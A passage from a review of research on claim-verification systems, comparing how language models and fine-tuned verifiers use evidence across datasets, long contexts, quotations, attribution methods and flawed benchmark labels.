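That example comes from CounterFact, one of two synthetic datasets in the comparison. All the claims in CounterFact are false. The supporting evidence repeats the claim word for word, and the refuting evidence states the true fact. In ConflictQA, the claims are answers that an older Llama model gave from memory, with passages for and against them, some written by language models. The table shows average scores, converted to the −1 to 1 scale because the study's appendix reports the sum of the three terms, not their average.

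| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, refuting | Llama 3.1 8B, supporting | Pythia 6.9B, refuting | Pythia 6.9B, supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.13 | 0.37 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| ConflictQA | −0.07 | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| DRUID | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The synthetic data in ConflictQA exaggerated two opposite tendencies. Both models followed its supporting passages closely, probably because those passages directly stated what a similar model already remembered. The models moved away from its refuting passages, which contradicted a language model's own answer. On DRUID, neither model moved away from refuting evidence on average, and Llama used supporting evidence much less than it did on ConflictQA.

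Memory conflicts are also rarer in DRUID. In the synthetic datasets, every claim comes with one supporting and one refuting text, so any definite answer the model gives contradicts one of them, and the conflict rate is about 50% by design. In DRUID, Llama's answer from the claim alone conflicted with about 24% of the supporting and refuting evidence.

The abstract's broader claim, that synthetic data inflates context use, holds for some prompts but not others. Averaged over all samples, Llama scored 0.28 on DRUID, slightly above its 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. For those scores, the researchers had tried about 21 prompts on DRUID samples and used the one that worked best. With a plain prompt and no worked examples, Llama scored 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on each of the others, which fits the claim.

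Accuracy reveals little here about whether a model uses its evidence. Llama answered "false" to 87% of the claims with refuting evidence, but it had answered "false" to 92% of them without any evidence. In the 909 samples with supporting evidence, adding that evidence reduced "false" verdicts from 528 to 124, but "true" verdicts rose only from 370 to 500 and most of the rest became "none". When the evidence was insufficient (excluding samples that leaned towards support), Llama correctly answered "none" 60% of the time and Pythia 1%.

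Word overlap between claim and evidence hardly predicted context use on DRUID, though it did predict it for ConflictQA's supporting passages. The source mattered more, and both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. The researchers attribute this to the direct, assertive style of fact-checking articles. Many of these articles also state a verdict, which a model can adopt without using the facts behind it.

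### Long contexts and the position of the evidence

DRUID's pieces of evidence are at most 300 words long, but a system that pastes several whole pages into a prompt also has to find the relevant passage. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this by hiding the gold evidence in filler from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They varied the total length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and placed the evidence at eleven positions, from the beginning to the end.

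Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle, and it tended to fall as the text grew longer. Qwen2.5-7B's results on FEVEROUS show how large the effect can be. The ranges run from the worst to the best result across the four text lengths.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claim only | 62% |
| Claim and evidence, no filler | 82% |
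| Evidence at the beginning | 69–75% |
| Evidence in the middle | 52–63% |
| Evidence at the end | 67–76% |

The model gained 20 points from the evidence sentences when they stood alone, but it did worse than with no evidence when the same sentences were in the middle of 16,384 tokens. That drop therefore doesn't show that the model ignores evidence. The larger Qwen3-32B was steadier, and its average accuracy stayed above its claim-only level at every position and length.

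Text about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant. Search results are usually about the claim's subject and may contain misleading near-matches, so this experiment could understate the difficulty of real retrieval.

### Right verdicts with the wrong quotation

A verifier can also find a passage on the right subject and accept a claim that the passage doesn't establish. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, give an example where the verdict "supports" was correct but the quoted text referred to a different date. They measure how often the quotation is good enough with the warranted supports proportion:

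WSP = "supports" verdicts whose quotation entails the claim / all "supports" verdicts

Three open models were prompted to give a verdict and quote their evidence on four datasets. An NLI model then decided whether the quotation entailed the claim. Two of the datasets, 5PILS and DP, use evidence retrieved from several documents. Each table cell gives accuracy, then WSP.

| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma2-9B |
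|---|---|---|---|
| 5PILS | 71.8 / 50.2 | 76.4 / 34.9 | 74.8 / 44.8 |
| DP | 57.9 / 45.9 | 67.4 / 29.7 | 61.9 / 37.2 |
| FEVER | 88.2 / 68.7 | 81.7 / 47.8 | 88.7 / 49.7 |
| SciFact | 69.7 / 48.1 | 67.6 / 29.9 | 76.1 / 40.0 |

Llama's results on DP, which look alarming, come from two measures that cover different things. Accuracy covers every claim, while WSP covers only the "supports" verdicts, including wrong ones, whose quotations should fail. A verdict with no recoverable quotation also counts as a failure.

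The check is also strict. On FEVER and SciFact, the models had one annotated sentence as evidence, so the dataset's label shows whether "supports" was justified. The check approved only 58.5% of the justified verdicts, along with 8.2% of the unjustified ones. The other justified verdicts failed either because the NLI model was too strict or because the verifier quoted too little of the sentence. Dey and Collomosse therefore treat WSP as a lower bound and use it to compare systems.

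The problem remains with retrieved evidence. In a separate audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 49% of Qwen3-4B's quotations adequate on 5PILS and 45% on DP, though the samples were small. One cause is patchwork, where one document supports the person in a claim and another supports the event, but no document connects the two.

Dey and Collomosse's remedy, SIFT, splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds a quotation for each part, and checks the quotations against the whole claim. This last step matters because splitting alone lowered accuracy on FEVER by up to 27.6 points. For Llama on DP, SIFT raised WSP from 29.7 to 68.1 but cut accuracy from 67.4 to 53.8. Some of the correct verdicts it lost were probably lucky guesses, but they acknowledge that SIFT also fails to recognize some claims that the evidence supports.

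*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that applies such checks as fixed rules. For instance, it replaces a definite verdict with NEI if the verifier marks the evidence as not covering the whole claim. For claims that someone "said" or "announced" something, a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. The coverage rule relies on the verifier's own assessment, so it can't catch cases where the verifier marks incomplete evidence as complete.

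### Tracing a verdict back to its evidence

Attribution methods estimate the influence of each piece of evidence without relying on what the verifier quotes. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, used two of them, LIME and SHAP. Both keep the claim fixed, run the verifier on many subsets of the evidence and approximate its output as

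prediction ≈ sum of each piece's contribution + baseline

Suppose a verifier gives "supports" a baseline probability of 0.50 with no evidence, 0.85 with sentence A, 0.55 with sentence B and 0.90 with both. SHAP calculates each sentence's contribution by averaging the change in probability from adding it, over every order in which the sentences can be added. Here the order makes no difference, so A contributes 0.35 and B contributes 0.05.

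Bussotti and colleagues compared five verifiers on four datasets, mixing irrelevant text into the evidence. RoBERTa and GFCE, a small model that also learns to pick out its evidence, were fine-tuned. The other three were prompted language models. Attribution takes hundreds of runs per claim, so they applied it to only one of the three prompted models, Llama 3.1 70B.

On the real claims of AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated the verdicts of both fine-tuned models. On FEVEROUS with two labels, RoBERTa's "refutes" verdicts depended mostly on relevant evidence, but its "supports" verdicts depended mostly on the baseline, so it may have learned to accept a claim unless something contradicted it. The evidence influenced Llama's verdicts more, though the researchers ran it on only 100 subsets per claim, compared with 500 for the other models, and treat its results as qualitative.

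This is the most direct sign that fine-tuned verifiers rely on something other than evidence when the claims are real. It does not show that they follow the claim's wording, because the baseline also reflects any general preference for one verdict. The result also comes partly from runs with most of the evidence missing, and the verifier may never have been trained on such input. On FEVEROUS, the search step found only 36% of the gold evidence for both the training and test data. Training on claims whose evidence is often missing would encourage a model to learn other cues.

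The prompted models also listed the evidence they labeled as useful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at separating useful evidence from irrelevant text. Bussotti and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the listed evidence determined the verdict.

### When the label is at fault

Some apparent neglect of evidence is due to wrong or debatable benchmark labels. Seo and colleagues ran four large language models on 1,749 examples from 14 verification benchmarks and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label but gave reasoning that three automated judges accepted. Human annotators then examined the 344 such cases. The label was wrong in 117 and debatable in 159, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68. Wrong and debatable labels together made up about 16% of the 1,749 examples.

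A fifth of the debatable examples depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A verifier that accepts such a claim is using a fact from outside the document, which an evidence test could count as reliance on memory. But hardly any text can be understood without some background knowledge, and benchmarks differ on how much they allow.

Errors of this kind lower scores more on paired tests than on single examples. If 6.7% of labels were wrong, as in this sample, and the errors were independent, a faultless verifier would score 93% on single examples but only 0.933² = 87% on pairs. The other 13% of pairs would look like failures to follow the evidence.

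The 16% isn't an estimate for verification benchmarks in general. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out unverifiable statements and balanced the labels, and nobody inspected the remaining 1,405 examples. The rate also varied widely between datasets, and only one of the 90 SciFact examples was debatable. The sample did not include FEVER or VitaminC.

Correcting the labels and removing the debatable cases moved the fine-tuned MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine verifiers. Seo and colleagues plausibly conclude that bad labels distort rankings, but their selection method also favours large language models. An example became a candidate for correction or removal only if one of these models disagreed with its label. This probably explains why o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 on the debatable examples, compared with MiniCheck's 30.9.

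Even with accurate labels, not every benchmark would be a good test of evidence use. For *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write out the reasoning for 24,000 examples from nine datasets. Most examples required only finding a statement directly in the evidence, and some datasets tested almost nothing beyond matching words.

### Which of these verifiers were fine-tuned

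| Study | Prompted models | Fine-tuned verifiers | Trained on VitaminC-style pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B | None | None |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | Five | None | None |
| Dey and Collomosse | Four | None | None |
| Bussotti and colleagues | Three | RoBERTa, GFCE | None |
| Seo and colleagues | Twelve | MiniCheck, ClearCheck | None |

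The DRUID study, which repeats the remark that fine-tuned verifiers ignore evidence, therefore didn't test it.

ClearCheck, which Seo and colleagues trained, comes closest to using contrastive training. They made some of its negative examples by removing documents that a statement depended on, and others by changing a detail in the statement. Adding this data to ordinary NLI examples raised macro-F1 from 81.1 to 83.8, with the largest gains on claims that need several steps of reasoning. They didn't test whether changing the evidence changed the model's verdicts.

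Whether VitaminC's higher flip rates carry over to web evidence therefore remains untested. DRUID includes 451 claims with evidence on both sides, which would suit such a test. The opposing texts form naturally occurring contrastive pairs, although they differ in far more than a single fact.
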